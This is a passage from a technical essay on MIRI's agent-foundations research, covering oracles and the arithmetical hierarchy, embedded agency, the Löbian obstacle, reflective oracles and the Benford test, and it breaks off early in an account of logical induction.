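Turing introduced the oracle in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939) and said of its nature only that it could not be a machine. His version was stronger than a halting oracle because it could answer any question of the kind L could not answer, such as whether a computable function takes the value 0 infinitely often. He showed that the Riemann hypothesis is such a question by restating it as the claim that for each number T, some number M passes a certain computable test. No general method answers every question of this kind, but a machine with no time limit can still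 settle a particular one if a proof or disproof exists.

A halting oracle removes all uncertainty about what follows from PA. A reasoner can ask the oracle whether a search for a PA proof of a sentence would ever stop, and whether a search for a proof of its negation would. If neither would stop, PA leaves the sentence undecided, which a machine with unlimited time but no oracle might never discover. The reasoner can also use the oracle to learn whether PA is consistent and whether any given ordinary program stops.

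But it doesn't determine this for programs that use the oracle themselves. Turing proved the corresponding fact for his own oracle by reusing his earlier argument about ordinary machines. Suppose an oracle machine could identify the oracle machines that print digits forever. Another oracle machine could then go through them in order and print, as its n-th digit, the opposite of the n-th machine's n-th digit. This machine would also print digits forever, so it would have some place K in the order, and its K-th digit would have to be the opposite of itself.

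A stronger oracle could answer questions about machines that use the halting oracle. In *Hypercomputer*, Yudkowsky calls the original a level-1 halting oracle and the stronger one a level-2 halting oracle. Answering questions about machines that use the level-2 oracle requires a level-3 oracle, and so on without end. Logicians call the resulting ranking of questions the arithmetical hierarchy.

Claim 2 is therefore true of an untimed machine asked about computations that finish, and of an oracle machine asked about ordinary programs or the consequences of PA. It is false of a fixed machine asked about programs that run longer than it can, and of an oracle machine asked about others like itself. A limit procedure's guesses eventually become correct on the questions it can answer, but the reasoner can't be certain of them at any finite time. Claim 2 isn't true under any of the four meanings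 if the reasoner has to predict every machine with the same powers as its own.

### Which meaning MIRI used

Soares's Jupiter-sized computer is a fixed machine, but Yudkowsky used more than one meaning of "unlimited computing power". In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), he asks for the formula of an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an "unphysically large finite computer". Two sentences later he writes of supposing "hypercomputation". He uses "hypercomputer" to mean an imaginary device that answers a precise question that finite computers, however large, can't answer even in the limit.

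His first example of such a question depends on a general solution to the halting problem, which Putnam's procedure does solve in the limit, with one change of guess. So the "limit" in his definition presumably has to come with a way of recognising the final answer, though he doesn't say so.

Yudkowsky knew that the finite and infinite cases differ, but thought the difference often had little practical importance. Nobody will ever run a computation of 10^(10^100) steps, so he treated vast finite computations as "pragmatically equivalent" to ones that need a hypercomputer. Either can be used to state a relationship that would be cumbersome to express with small computers. He also thought that reducing a problem to a vast but finite computation can sometimes be an improvement, because the infinite cases have mathematical pitfalls. One of his examples is AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that limits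 both the length and the running time of the programs it considers.

A more careful statement appears in the LessWrong comments on Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, a post about how research on friendly AI might also speed up unfriendly AI. One commenter described MIRI's work on unbounded solutions as looking for ways to solve the problem with a hypercomputer. After another objected that this assumption would lead mostly to paradoxes, the first explained that a very powerful computer should be able to take the hypercomputer's place: "Roughly, the unbounded algorithm should be a limit of bounded algorithms."

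The commenter listed five permitted operations:

- Solomonoff induction
- optimising an arbitrary function
- evaluating an arbitrary probabilistic program, meaning one that makes random choices
- searching for a proof of a statement, and finding it if there is one
- solving infinitely many equations together, provided that they are known to be solvable

The commenter says that in each case bounded algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the ideal result, though they may need a very large amount of computing power.

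This is the limit procedure, or something close to it. The description leaves out that the user may not know which of the "arbitrarily good approximations" are good. For example, a large enough computer searching for a proof will find one if it exists. If none exists, the user can only guess this from the failure to find one so far, and no finite amount of searching will show how good the guess is.

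AIXI, the usual model of an unbounded solution, fails the commenter's test. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that AIXI is not limit computable, so no procedure of Putnam's kind settles on its actions. They also constructed a limit computable version that comes within any chosen margin ε of the highest expected reward. The margin matters because two actions may be exactly equally good. The action that looks best might then keep changing forever as the estimates improve, whereas an agent that accepts any action within ε of the best can eventually settle on one. Solomonoff induction is limit computable in its normalised form, where the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). That work also argues that any ideal for a perfect agent should meet the commenter's condition, because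 an algorithm should be able to keep approaching the ideal the longer it runs.

MIRI and its defenders used "unlimited computing power" to mean a fixed machine, a limit procedure and an oracle machine, and never chose between them. For most of the problems on MIRI's list, this ambiguity didn't matter. The LessWrong entry *Unbounded analysis* argues that anyone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power can't solve it with less, and this holds whichever meaning is used. For example, nobody knew what program the diamond-maker should run on any of these machines. Logical uncertainty is different, because whether it remains a problem at all depends on which machine one imagines.

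### Whose computing power

Logical uncertainty depends less on a computer's size than on its size relative to what it has to predict. A laptop can work out everything about noughts and crosses, but a computer the size of Jupiter can't work out everything about every program that another computer that size might run.

*Unbounded analysis* makes a related distinction. Researchers sometimes call an agent "unbounded" for reasons other than its computing power:

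- It knows its environment perfectly.
- It can simulate its environment completely, because the agent is larger or the environment is very simple.
- The environment waits while the agent computes its next move.
- Nothing passes between the agent and its environment except sensory input and the agent's actions.

The entry calls set-ups with these properties "unrealistic" to distinguish them from ones that merely need too much computing power. Shannon's perfect chess player both needs an impossible amount of computing and has an unrealistic environment, a board that it can simulate completely and that doesn't change while it chooses a move. Removing the limit on computing doesn't require any of the four simplifications. A researcher can imagine a machine of any size and still place it in a world that contains machines as large. MIRI's own answer to the puzzle starts from this possibility.

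Researchers often give different amounts of computing power to different parts of a model. *Unbounded analysis* says that the known specification of an ideal reward-maximiser works if the agent has unlimited computing power and its environment does not. In a two-agent model that Yudkowsky describes, agent Y has a strong hypercomputer and a weak proof system, and agent X has the reverse. Y can predict X directly, while X can only prove things about Y. The hypercomputers are a convenient way to specify who can predict whom, and Yudkowsky didn't think real agents would need impossible powers to be related in this way.

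Some uses of unlimited computing power can remove the problem under study. *Unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. If the agent can simulate the successor exactly, it never has to reason about the successor in general terms, which is the interesting part of the problem. According to the entry, a chief sign of this mistake is that the paper was too easy to write. The entry recommends stating exactly what the simplification removed and requiring the next solution to include it. In this case, the agent has to approve a successor without knowing everything the successor will do. The next model the entry considers still allows the agent an unlimited search for proofs.

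The phrase "unlimited computing power" can refer to the computer on which researchers imagine running their program, or to the reasoner they want to describe. If claim 1 is about the researchers' computer and claim 2 is about the reasoner, the three claims no longer contradict each other. A reasoner with no limits might have no logical uncertainty, but even with an unlimited computer, researchers would still not have known how a reasoner limited to 10⁵⁰ steps should assign its probabilities.

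Their computer would help somewhat. Given a list of questions about computations that finish, and a rule for scoring probabilities against the true answers, it could run every program up to a certain length for 10⁵⁰ steps and keep the one with the best score. But the researchers would have to supply the questions and the scoring rule. If the list were short enough, the winning program might just store the answers and be useless for any other question.

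## The answer that an agent must reason about computations larger than itself

MIRI's answer to the puzzle is that claim 2 is false. However powerful an agent becomes, it is still part of the world it has to predict, so that world always contains a computation too large for it to run. Soares and Fallenstein put this in one sentence of the agenda: reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner "is inherently a problem of reasoning under logical uncertainty". They didn't spell out the argument, but other writing from MIRI supplies the steps:

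1. The agent is part of its world.
2. The computation that carries the world forward therefore includes the agent's own computation.
3. The agent can't run a computation that includes all of its own steps and others besides, because it would run out of steps.
4. A more powerful agent adds its extra steps to the world's computation too, so it never catches up.

An agent reasoning about a computation larger than itself might know every law of its world and still not know what will happen. Its uncertainty would be logical, because the facts it is missing would follow from those it already knows.

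The plainest statement of step 3 is on a July 2015 slide. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, noted that finding out what an environment does takes more computing power than the environment has. AIXI therefore can't handle environments that contain systems as powerful as itself. They called this "a pretty fundamental flaw", then presented a way around it later in the talk.

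Soares drew the same contrast in a comment under MIRI's essay on its approach. He wrote that AIXI is large enough to contain every environment it might face, whereas MIRI needed algorithms that build "a world model of the world that you're inside of". In 2016 he addressed computation more explicitly, saying that there were basic gaps in the theory of how to reason well about long-running computations, "and doubly so when those computations are the reasoner's source code".

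Orseau and Ring had already made the complaint about AIXI in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012). They pointed out that in the usual framework, the agent's computation happens outside the environment, and compared this to dualism in the philosophy of mind.

The fullest account came later, in *Embedded Agency*, by the MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019). They describe a player called Alexei, who sees a video game only through its screen and affects it only through a controller. Alexei can hold the whole game in his mind, so he may be unsure which game he is playing, but not what a given game will do. Another agent, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change, and she is smaller than it and made of the same parts. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant wanted a theory of agents like Emmy. They objected that AIXI defines rationality by constructing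 an agent much bigger than its environment, which Emmy can't be. They didn't object to AIXI being impossible to run, since a theory can explain something without anyone running it.

### A world with the agent in it

Suppose an agent takes 10⁵⁰ steps to choose an action, and everything else in its world takes 10⁴⁰ steps in the same time. Because the agent is part of its world, the world's computation has 10⁵⁰ + 10⁴⁰ steps. An agent that tries to run all of it has to simulate itself, including its simulation of itself, and never finishes. Giving the agent 10⁶⁰ steps doesn't help, because the world's computation then has 10⁶⁰ + 10⁴⁰ steps.

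But this agent can easily run the other 10⁴⁰ steps. The four steps of the argument show only that the agent can't run a whole that includes itself, not that it must be uncertain about the weather or other people. That conclusion needs the further premise that the rest of the world contains computations about as long as the agent's own. The premise is very plausible for real agents. Simulating the atoms of a computer chip, for example, takes far more steps than the chip performs.

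An agent can leave itself out of what it simulates as long as nothing else depends on how it computes. AIXI does this by simulating everything else and treating its own action as an input, trying each possible action in turn. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, recounts a game Soares devised in which the agent's computing does matter. A box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one, but an agent that reverses a hash, which takes a great deal of computing, can open the box and take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI can't understand this game because it has no notion that its thinking happens in hardware. Wyeth finds the example weak, since a practical version of AIXI that controls what runs on its hardware would learn from experience that certain computations precede heat. He prefers the example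 of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. AIXI plans its actions and doesn't predict them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

Memory raises a separate difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant write that "an agent can't fit inside its own head", because a model of the agent in every detail would be as big as the agent. They accept, however, that a description can be much smaller than what it describes. A program can contain its own text, and a few laws and starting conditions might specify a whole universe. Emmy might know the true physics and initial state of her world but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. She would then have no empirical uncertainty about which universe she is in, but a great deal of logical uncertainty about what happens in it.

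If even the shortest description of the world is too long for Emmy to store, the truth isn't among her hypotheses, and several guarantees for Bayesian learning fail. For instance, her probabilities may swing back and forth forever. This problem also comes from being smaller than the world, but it isn't logical uncertainty, because the facts she lacks don't follow from anything she believes.

### A successor smarter than its parent

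Soares and Fallenstein thought people would likely build a generally intelligent system that then improves itself or builds a better one. The safety of the result would depend on how well the original system reasoned about its successor. The original system could not check what a smarter successor would do in every situation, because it would then already know all of the successor's actions, and the successor would not be smarter. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this observation the Vingean principle in 2013, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for humans to predict smarter-than-human agents.

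A parent limited to 10⁵⁰ steps can't run a successor that uses 10⁶⁰, but it may still be able to prove things about it. Soares and Fallenstein thought that existing verification techniques could ensure that a "smart" military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. They thought an artificial general commanding a whole war was a different matter, because it would devise strategies that nobody had listed in advance. The parent has to reason about such a successor in general terms.

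This principle became part of the method in MIRI's work on self-modifying agents. An agent that could simulate its successor exactly could easily approve it, but MIRI's researchers regarded this as a bad unbounded solution. The parent would have to be larger than the successor, so each generation would be weaker than the one before, and the model would no longer describe self-improvement. They therefore required the parent to approve the successor without knowing its exact actions, which critics can read as a concession.

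The next model used proofs to meet the requirement. Its deterministic agents lived in a world with known rules and could search for proofs without limit, but nobody knew how to build the self-modifying agent even in this setting. The parent could try to argue that its successor reasons as it does, and that its own reasoning is sound, so the successor's must be too. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, let alone that everything it proves is true. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle, after a related theorem by Martin Löb.

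The Löbian obstacle remains even with unlimited computing power, but this doesn't give MIRI grounds to reject claim 2. The obstacle isn't logical uncertainty in the strict sense, because the consistency of the parent's axioms doesn't follow from those axioms. The part of the successor problem that is logical uncertainty is the parent's shortage of computing steps, which a large enough parent wouldn't have.

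### Two players who read each other's code

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are ordinary deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the exact state of the world, including the other's code, so neither has any empirical uncertainty. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails. The first predicts that in turn and chooses tails, which contradicts the assumption that it would choose heads. Assuming that the first player will choose tails leads to the same kind of contradiction.

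The difficulty is the assumption that each player can work out the other's choice. If each runs the other's code, both loop forever. In a 1987 passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, the game theorist Ken Binmore wrote that a machine can predict its opponents, but it can't do so perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Halting oracles don't help if both players have them, because a machine with a halting oracle can't in general predict another machine that has one.

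This is logical uncertainty only if the players have a deadline. Without one, they simulate each other forever and neither moves, so there is no move to be uncertain about. If each must choose within 10⁵⁰ steps, both move, and their code determines their choices. They can't both get the result they want, so at least one must have failed to predict the other. That player knew everything needed to determine the opponent's move but could not derive it in time.

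Demski and Garrabrant compare such cases to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently. Making the map would be easy if the road were already fixed, but here the road depends on what the map shows.

### Predicting one's own choice

An agent cannot find out what it will do by running a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to finish before the agent does while going through all the same steps. An agent whose behaviour is simple may not need to run itself. For example, a program that always prints "yes" can contain a correct statement of its own output. But if an agent's choice depends on long deliberation, there may be no quicker way for it to learn what it will choose than to deliberate.

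Knowing the answer can also do harm. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that may take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own code and that of its small universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect it to take the ten, but an agent that searches for long enough always takes the five:

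1. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0".
2. Suppose that S has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and the agent takes the five.
3. The first half of S is then true, because the universe pays 5. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic a false condition implies anything.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true, and the agent's own logic can establish this.
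5. Löb's theorem says that whenever a system proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", it also proves S. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the five.

The proof resembles circular reasoning but is logically correct. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because the longer search causes the mistake.

An agent that uses probabilities runs into a similar problem. If it is certain that it won't take the ten, calculating the expected value of taking it means dividing zero by zero. So it seems to need some doubt about its choice while it is choosing. Soares made a related point about two copies of a program playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. To reason that the copies will act alike, he wrote, an agent needs probabilities for "the function I compute outputs cooperate" and for its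 opposite, although one of these is logically impossible.

This supports MIRI's answer in a way that doesn't depend on size. More computing power made the agent with the two bills worse, and it might need a theory of logical uncertainty to choose well. But the example shows a fault in one way of choosing. An agent can know everything about the universe and still choose correctly by calculating how much the universe would pay if another program replaced its choice with each option, at least when the universe contains no copies or predictors of the agent.

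### Large computations with short answers

A small agent can predict a computation far larger than itself if it has a shortcut. For example, no physical computer could multiply 10¹⁰⁰ sevens together one at a time, but we can still work out the last digit of the product. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and 10¹⁰⁰ is divisible by 4, so the last digit is 1.

Step 3 of MIRI's argument is about running a computation, but the conclusion is about knowing its result. The conclusion follows only if "larger than the agent" means that the agent has no shortcut for finding the result in time. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some computations have no shortcut that is fast enough, but it doesn't show that any particular rival, storm or successor is such a computation.

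This weakens the word "inherently" more than the practical case. An agent that hasn't found a shortcut is just as uncertain as one for which no shortcut exists, and whether a shortcut exists is often a hard logical question. For example, many experts believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis until OpenAI published its algorithm for 3-SAT in October 2026.

Partial shortcuts are more common. People predict that a chair will hold their weight without computing anything about its atoms. Demski and Garrabrant list such high-level models among the things an agent smaller than its world must have. These models help with many of the questions the agent cares about, but it still needs a way to be uncertain about the rest.

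### A chain of weaker successors

A parent could also avoid uncertainty by building only successors it can simulate. If the parent has 10⁵⁰ steps and wants to run its successor in a million different situations, the successor can have at most 10⁴⁴ steps, and its own successor 10³⁸. The eighth successor can have at most 100. Every parent in the chain knows exactly what its immediate successor will do in the situations it checks, but each successor is weaker than its parent, when the aim is to build stronger ones.

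A similar chain gets around the Löbian obstacle with a smaller drawback. One of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers suggested to MIRI that repeatedly adding axioms about trust would let agents create agents that create further agents, to any finite depth. The second set of axioms adds to a basic set the statement that the basic set is sound, and each later set adds that the one before it is sound, for, say, a million levels. An agent at the top can approve a successor one level down, which can approve one a level below that, until the chain ends after a million generations. The successors have weaker axioms but not necessarily slower computers, so a successor can outthink its parent in most respects.

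Soares agreed that such approaches help "in a sense". He explained that the best models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle reasoning about themselves, and that MIRI was studying the obstacle as a symptom of this, not because it was unwilling to pick a big number and give its agents a finite amount of self-trust. A million generations might be enough for an engineer who has to approve a particular system, but it only postpones the theorist's question of what makes self-trust reasonable.

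### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Reflective oracles, which came largely from MIRI, are the most serious test of MIRI's answer. Ordinary oracles form a hierarchy in which no machine can answer every question about machines of its own kind. A reflective oracle avoids this limit by sometimes answering at random.

Fallenstein and colleagues define it for programs that return 0 or 1 and may flip coins. A program can give the oracle the text of any program M, including one that uses the same oracle, together with a number p between 0 and 1. Roughly, the question is whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle follows these rules:

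- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then return the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were above 1/2, the program would return 1 less than half the time, and the rules would require the oracle to always answer 0, making q equal to 0. If q were below 1/2, the rules would require q to be 1. The only consistent value is 1/2, so the oracle flips a fair coin, the program returns 0 or 1 equally often, and neither answer is a false prediction. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can satisfy the rules for all such programs at once.

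An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, called 0 and 1, without simulating anyone. Let u₀ and u₁ be how much it values the outcomes of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a small program E that returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If action 0 is worth 0.8 and action 1 is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0. If the outcomes depend on chance or on other agents, E works them out by running a model of the world in which those agents also consult the oracle. The infinite loop doesn't arise, because each agent makes one query and stops.

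In Matching Pennies, two such agents each play heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by being the only one to switch. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that each equilibrium of a game has a reflective oracle that leads them to play it. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle the players share therefore determines which one they play.

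These agents know the rules of their world from the start. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) extended the idea to agents that have to learn how the others behave. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict another only if its prior gives some probability to the other's actual behaviour, which game theorists call a grain of truth. This is hard to ensure, because the agent that does best against a given class of opponents often falls outside that class. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player in one class cooperates until its own chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any mixture of these players is also in the class. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, some mixtures have a best reply outside it.

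Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to build a class that contains every computable way of behaving and also the Bayesian agents that do best against the class. Equally powerful agents can therefore include one another among their hypotheses, but they don't always learn to play well. If two Bayesian agents don't know that they are playing Matching Pennies, and their priors lead them to expect disaster from any departure from habit, one may play heads forever while the other repeats a fixed pattern that beats it two times in three. Agents do approach equilibrium if they explore more by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from their current beliefs.

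Reflective oracles are also less exotic than halting oracles. Leike and colleagues showed that a limit procedure can produce one. The procedure lists all queries and proposes rough answers to the first few. It then checks those answers by running the programs for a limited number of steps, and backtracks when the answers break the rules. The answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they have. It follows that no single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle.

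### Whether an embedded agent must be logically uncertain

The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues are embedded in a world that is itself a program. It contains them as ordinary parts, alongside other agents as powerful as they are, and they still act as perfect Bayesian reasoners about it. Demski and Garrabrant list the agents' need for unlimited processing power among the model's limitations, because the model thereby assumes that they know every consequence of their beliefs. But MIRI's answer seemed to rule out an agent that is both part of its world and logically omniscient. If "inherently" means that being embedded is enough to make an agent logically uncertain, reflective oracles are a counterexample.

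The agents in Matching Pennies are still uncertain about each other, as MIRI could reply, but nothing they know determines the opponent's move. That move depends on a random answer that the oracle hasn't yet given, so their uncertainty resembles uncertainty about a coin toss. The model avoids the contradiction by dropping the assumption that the players are deterministic.

A better reply is that the model keeps agents embedded in their world but removes the computations that are too large for them. All the machines in this world use the same oracle, so each can reason about the others, whereas a 10⁵⁰-step parent cannot fully compute what its 10⁶⁰-step successor will do. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents reasoning about others of similar or lower intelligence. That leaves out the smarter successor, the case that concerned MIRI most. The oracle is also not computable.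 Ordinary computers can only approximate it, and two players with a deadline and an approximate oracle would again predict each other imperfectly.

Fallenstein and colleagues suggested a more modest use for perfect reasoners inside a world. Studying them could help show which features of real systems come from limited reasoning and which come from the lack of a clean boundary between agent and environment. By that test, logical uncertainty comes mainly from limited reasoning. Other problems come from embedding. Wyeth's robot, for example, would have trouble with radiation however fast it computed. He also describes an agent on an island that could easily swim to a better one but stays because it isn't sure that, once in the water, it would choose to swim. That agent has a reflective oracle but is unsure what kind of agent it is, which it could find out by jumping in.

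So the answer to claim 2 depends on how the rest of the world changes as the agent gains computing power. Wyeth raises this as a difficulty for any theory of unbounded embedded agents. One can define such an agent as the limit of agents with more and more computing power, he notes, but the result may depend on how the agent's power grows relative to its environment's. If only the agent's power grows, it eventually has more than everything around it and remains uncertain only about itself and whatever it might build. If its rivals' power grows at the same rate, it never gets ahead of them. Soares's diamond-maker had a computer the size of Jupiter, an internet connection and a few robotic factories, which suggests a world otherwise like the Earth of 2015. Such a computer could simulate any other machine on the planet, but not the successors it might design in its factories.

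## Logical induction: an unbounded solution for a limited reasoner

An agent that can't run every computation in its world needs a rule for guessing the results of the ones it doesn't run. In 2015 Soares still listed finding such a rule among MIRI's open problems. By the end of 2016 MIRI's researchers had written down a rule and an algorithm that follows it.

The first of two stages came in April 2016, when MIRI announced that Garrabrant and his co-authors had split logical uncertainty into two problems and solved each separately, though nobody had an algorithm that solved both. The first problem was to notice logical relations between claims before being able to prove them. For example, "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1 even if nobody has run the program. The second was to notice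 how often claims of a certain kind are true and fall back on that frequency, as with the 10% for a distant digit of pi.

### Relations between unproved sentences

*Inductive Coherence* dealt with logical relations. To rule out algorithms that give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until they find its proof, Garrabrant and colleagues set conditions on whole sequences of sentences. They call a sequence φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … quickly computable if a program can write down φₙ in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Writing a sentence down can be easy even when proving it is very hard. If Mₙ(φ) is the probability the algorithm gives φ at stage n, the conditions are:

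1. The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If each sentence in a quickly computable sequence provably implies the next, Mₙ(φₙ) settles on some value.
3. If φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ are quickly computable, and for every n the axioms prove that exactly one of the three is true, then Mₙ(φₙ) + Mₙ(ψₙ) + Mₙ(χₙ) approaches 1.

Condition 3 is the strongest requirement. If ψₙ and χₙ are always contradictions, then φₙ is always a theorem, and its probability at stage n must approach 1 even if its shortest proof has 2^(2ⁿ) characters. A sequence that repeats a single sentence forever is also quickly computable, so any algorithm that meets the conditions is also coherent in the limit.

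The algorithm that meets these conditions approximates the process of building a theory from randomly chosen programs. At stage n it uses 2ⁿ strings of 2ⁿ random bits each, and averages over all possible values of the bits. Stage 5 involves 1,024 bits, which have about 10³⁰⁸ possible combinations, far more than the 10¹²⁰ variations in Shannon's chess tree. The conditions limit how many stages the algorithm needs to recognise a pattern, but not how long each stage takes.

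For the ten possible values of a distant digit of pi, the conditions make the probabilities approach a total of 1 but don't require an even split, so Garrabrant and colleagues had no reason to expect their algorithm to give each value a probability of 10%.

### The Benford test

Work on frequencies had begun a year earlier with a test case. By Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many natural collections begin with the digit 1. The exact figure is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, and the powers of 3 provably follow the law. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) considered a fast-growing sequence of powers of 3 that starts with 27 and 3²⁷, which is 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s, and they thought it unlikely that anyone would ever know its first digit. A reasoner that has to judge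 quickly whether the digit is 1 can hardly do better than to assign a probability of 0.301. An algorithm passes the Benford test if it stays within a set running time and the probabilities it gives for a first digit of 1 approach log₁₀ 2 as the sequence continues.

A programmer could pass the test by storing the number 0.30103, so the report also defines a general version. It covers every sequence of provable or refutable sentences whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin to any fast program. Suppose that a program W picks out some of the sentences. Among the first m that it picks, the fraction of provable ones must differ from the coin's probability p by less than

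c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m

where k(W) is the length of W in bits and c is a constant. Real coin flips would almost certainly satisfy this for every W. On any such sequence, the algorithm's probabilities must approach p.

The algorithm that passes the general test looks for the right comparison class. To judge sentence number N, it tries each of the fractions 0/N, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. For each fraction, it uses short programs to pick out similar, already settled sentences that were true more or less often than the fraction implies. For each discrepancy found this way, it looks for another short program that narrows the class and reduces the discrepancy. It outputs the fraction whose largest remaining discrepancy is smallest. If each program may run for time T(N), the procedure takes time proportional to at most N⁴ · T(N) · log T(N).

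If one keeps adding double negations to a provable sentence, the algorithm gives the resulting sentence a probability near 1. Garrabrant and colleagues didn't know whether the algorithm's probabilities settle for sentences that the axioms leave undecided. They also left open whether any algorithm could both pass the general test and approach a coherent assignment.

### Gamblers and late answers

A reasoner might learn to predict large computations by watching small ones, for instance by running a physics simulator on small scenes before guessing the result for a large one. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied a learner that tries to follow the best forecaster on a list. This is difficult because the computations keep getting larger, so their answers take longer and longer to arrive.

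The usual way to judge a forecaster is by its total loss, but this is misleading when outcomes are revealed after long delays. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and asks for one prediction before showing it, then flips another and asks for ten, then a third and asks for a hundred, with ten times as many predictions for each new coin. The best forecast is always 1/2, which under a squared-error penalty gives a loss of 1/4 each time. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses either 0 or 1. About nine tenths of all the predictions so far concern the latest coin, so whenever it lands heads, the gambler's average loss drops to at most 1/10, while the average loss from predicting 1/2 stays at 1/4. When it lands tails, the gambler does far worse. The two keep switching places forever, so a learner that compares total losses can't tell which is better. If there is also a gambler who is always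 certain of tails, no forecaster can bring its average shortfall against both gamblers down to zero. The same problem could arise without real randomness if a large simulation contained many copies of one chaotic subsystem.

The EvOp algorithm compares two forecasters only on a sparse selection of predictions, each made after the answer to the previous one arrived. This prevents a forecaster from getting credit a thousand times for one lucky guess about a coin toss. EvOp scores each forecaster against all the others and copies the one whose worst result is best. If some forecaster is optimal on a subsequence of the questions, EvOp's losses on that subsequence approach that forecaster's.

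This can take an extremely long time. Suppose the list of forecasters is finite and that, after step n, EvOp must wait until step 10ⁿ for the forecasters to disagree and for the answer to arrive. The bound on its learning time then jumps from 1 to 10, then to 10¹⁰, then to 10^(10^10), and higher confidence requires more jumps. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that calling their bounds "weak" was "an understatement". The theorem also guarantees nothing if every forecaster on the list is slightly worse than optimal.

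The solutions to the two problems were hard to combine because they get their probabilities in different ways. The solution for inductive coherence mixes theories that look consistent, which doesn't tie its probabilities to observed frequencies. EvOp copies forecasters with good records, so its probabilities for a sentence and the sentence's negation may come from forecasters that disagree. MIRI reported that the methods for each problem didn't seem to help with the other.

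### A market in sentences

The solution to both came from an old argument about betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. But as Ellery Eells noted in 1990, a bookmaker can win by knowing a logical fact that the bettor doesn't. Only a logically omniscient bettor is safe from every bookmaker. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) required bettors to be safe only from bookmakers who work efficiently.

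Their model has three parts:

- **A slow deductive process.** On day n it publishes a finite set of sentences, Dₙ, which includes everything it published before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
- **Prices.** On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner must buy and sell at the listed price. A price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%.
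- **Traders.** A trader is a program that writes a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. The function must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can change the order only slightly.

The value of a trader's shares may not be known yet, so the definition considers every plausible world. On day n, a plausible world is any way of labelling sentences true or false that agrees with Dₙ and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit, which means it risks a finite amount and its possible profit is unbounded. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey, describes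 the criterion in the same way, requiring that no such trader with bounded risk make unbounded profit.

Plausible worlds matter because the deductive process never proves or disproves some sentences. Suppose a trader pays $5 for ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. If the process then outputs "φ or ψ", at least ten of the shares pay out $1 each in every remaining world. The trader is at least $5 ahead, even if PA proves neither φ nor ψ.

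### A slow program with three outputs

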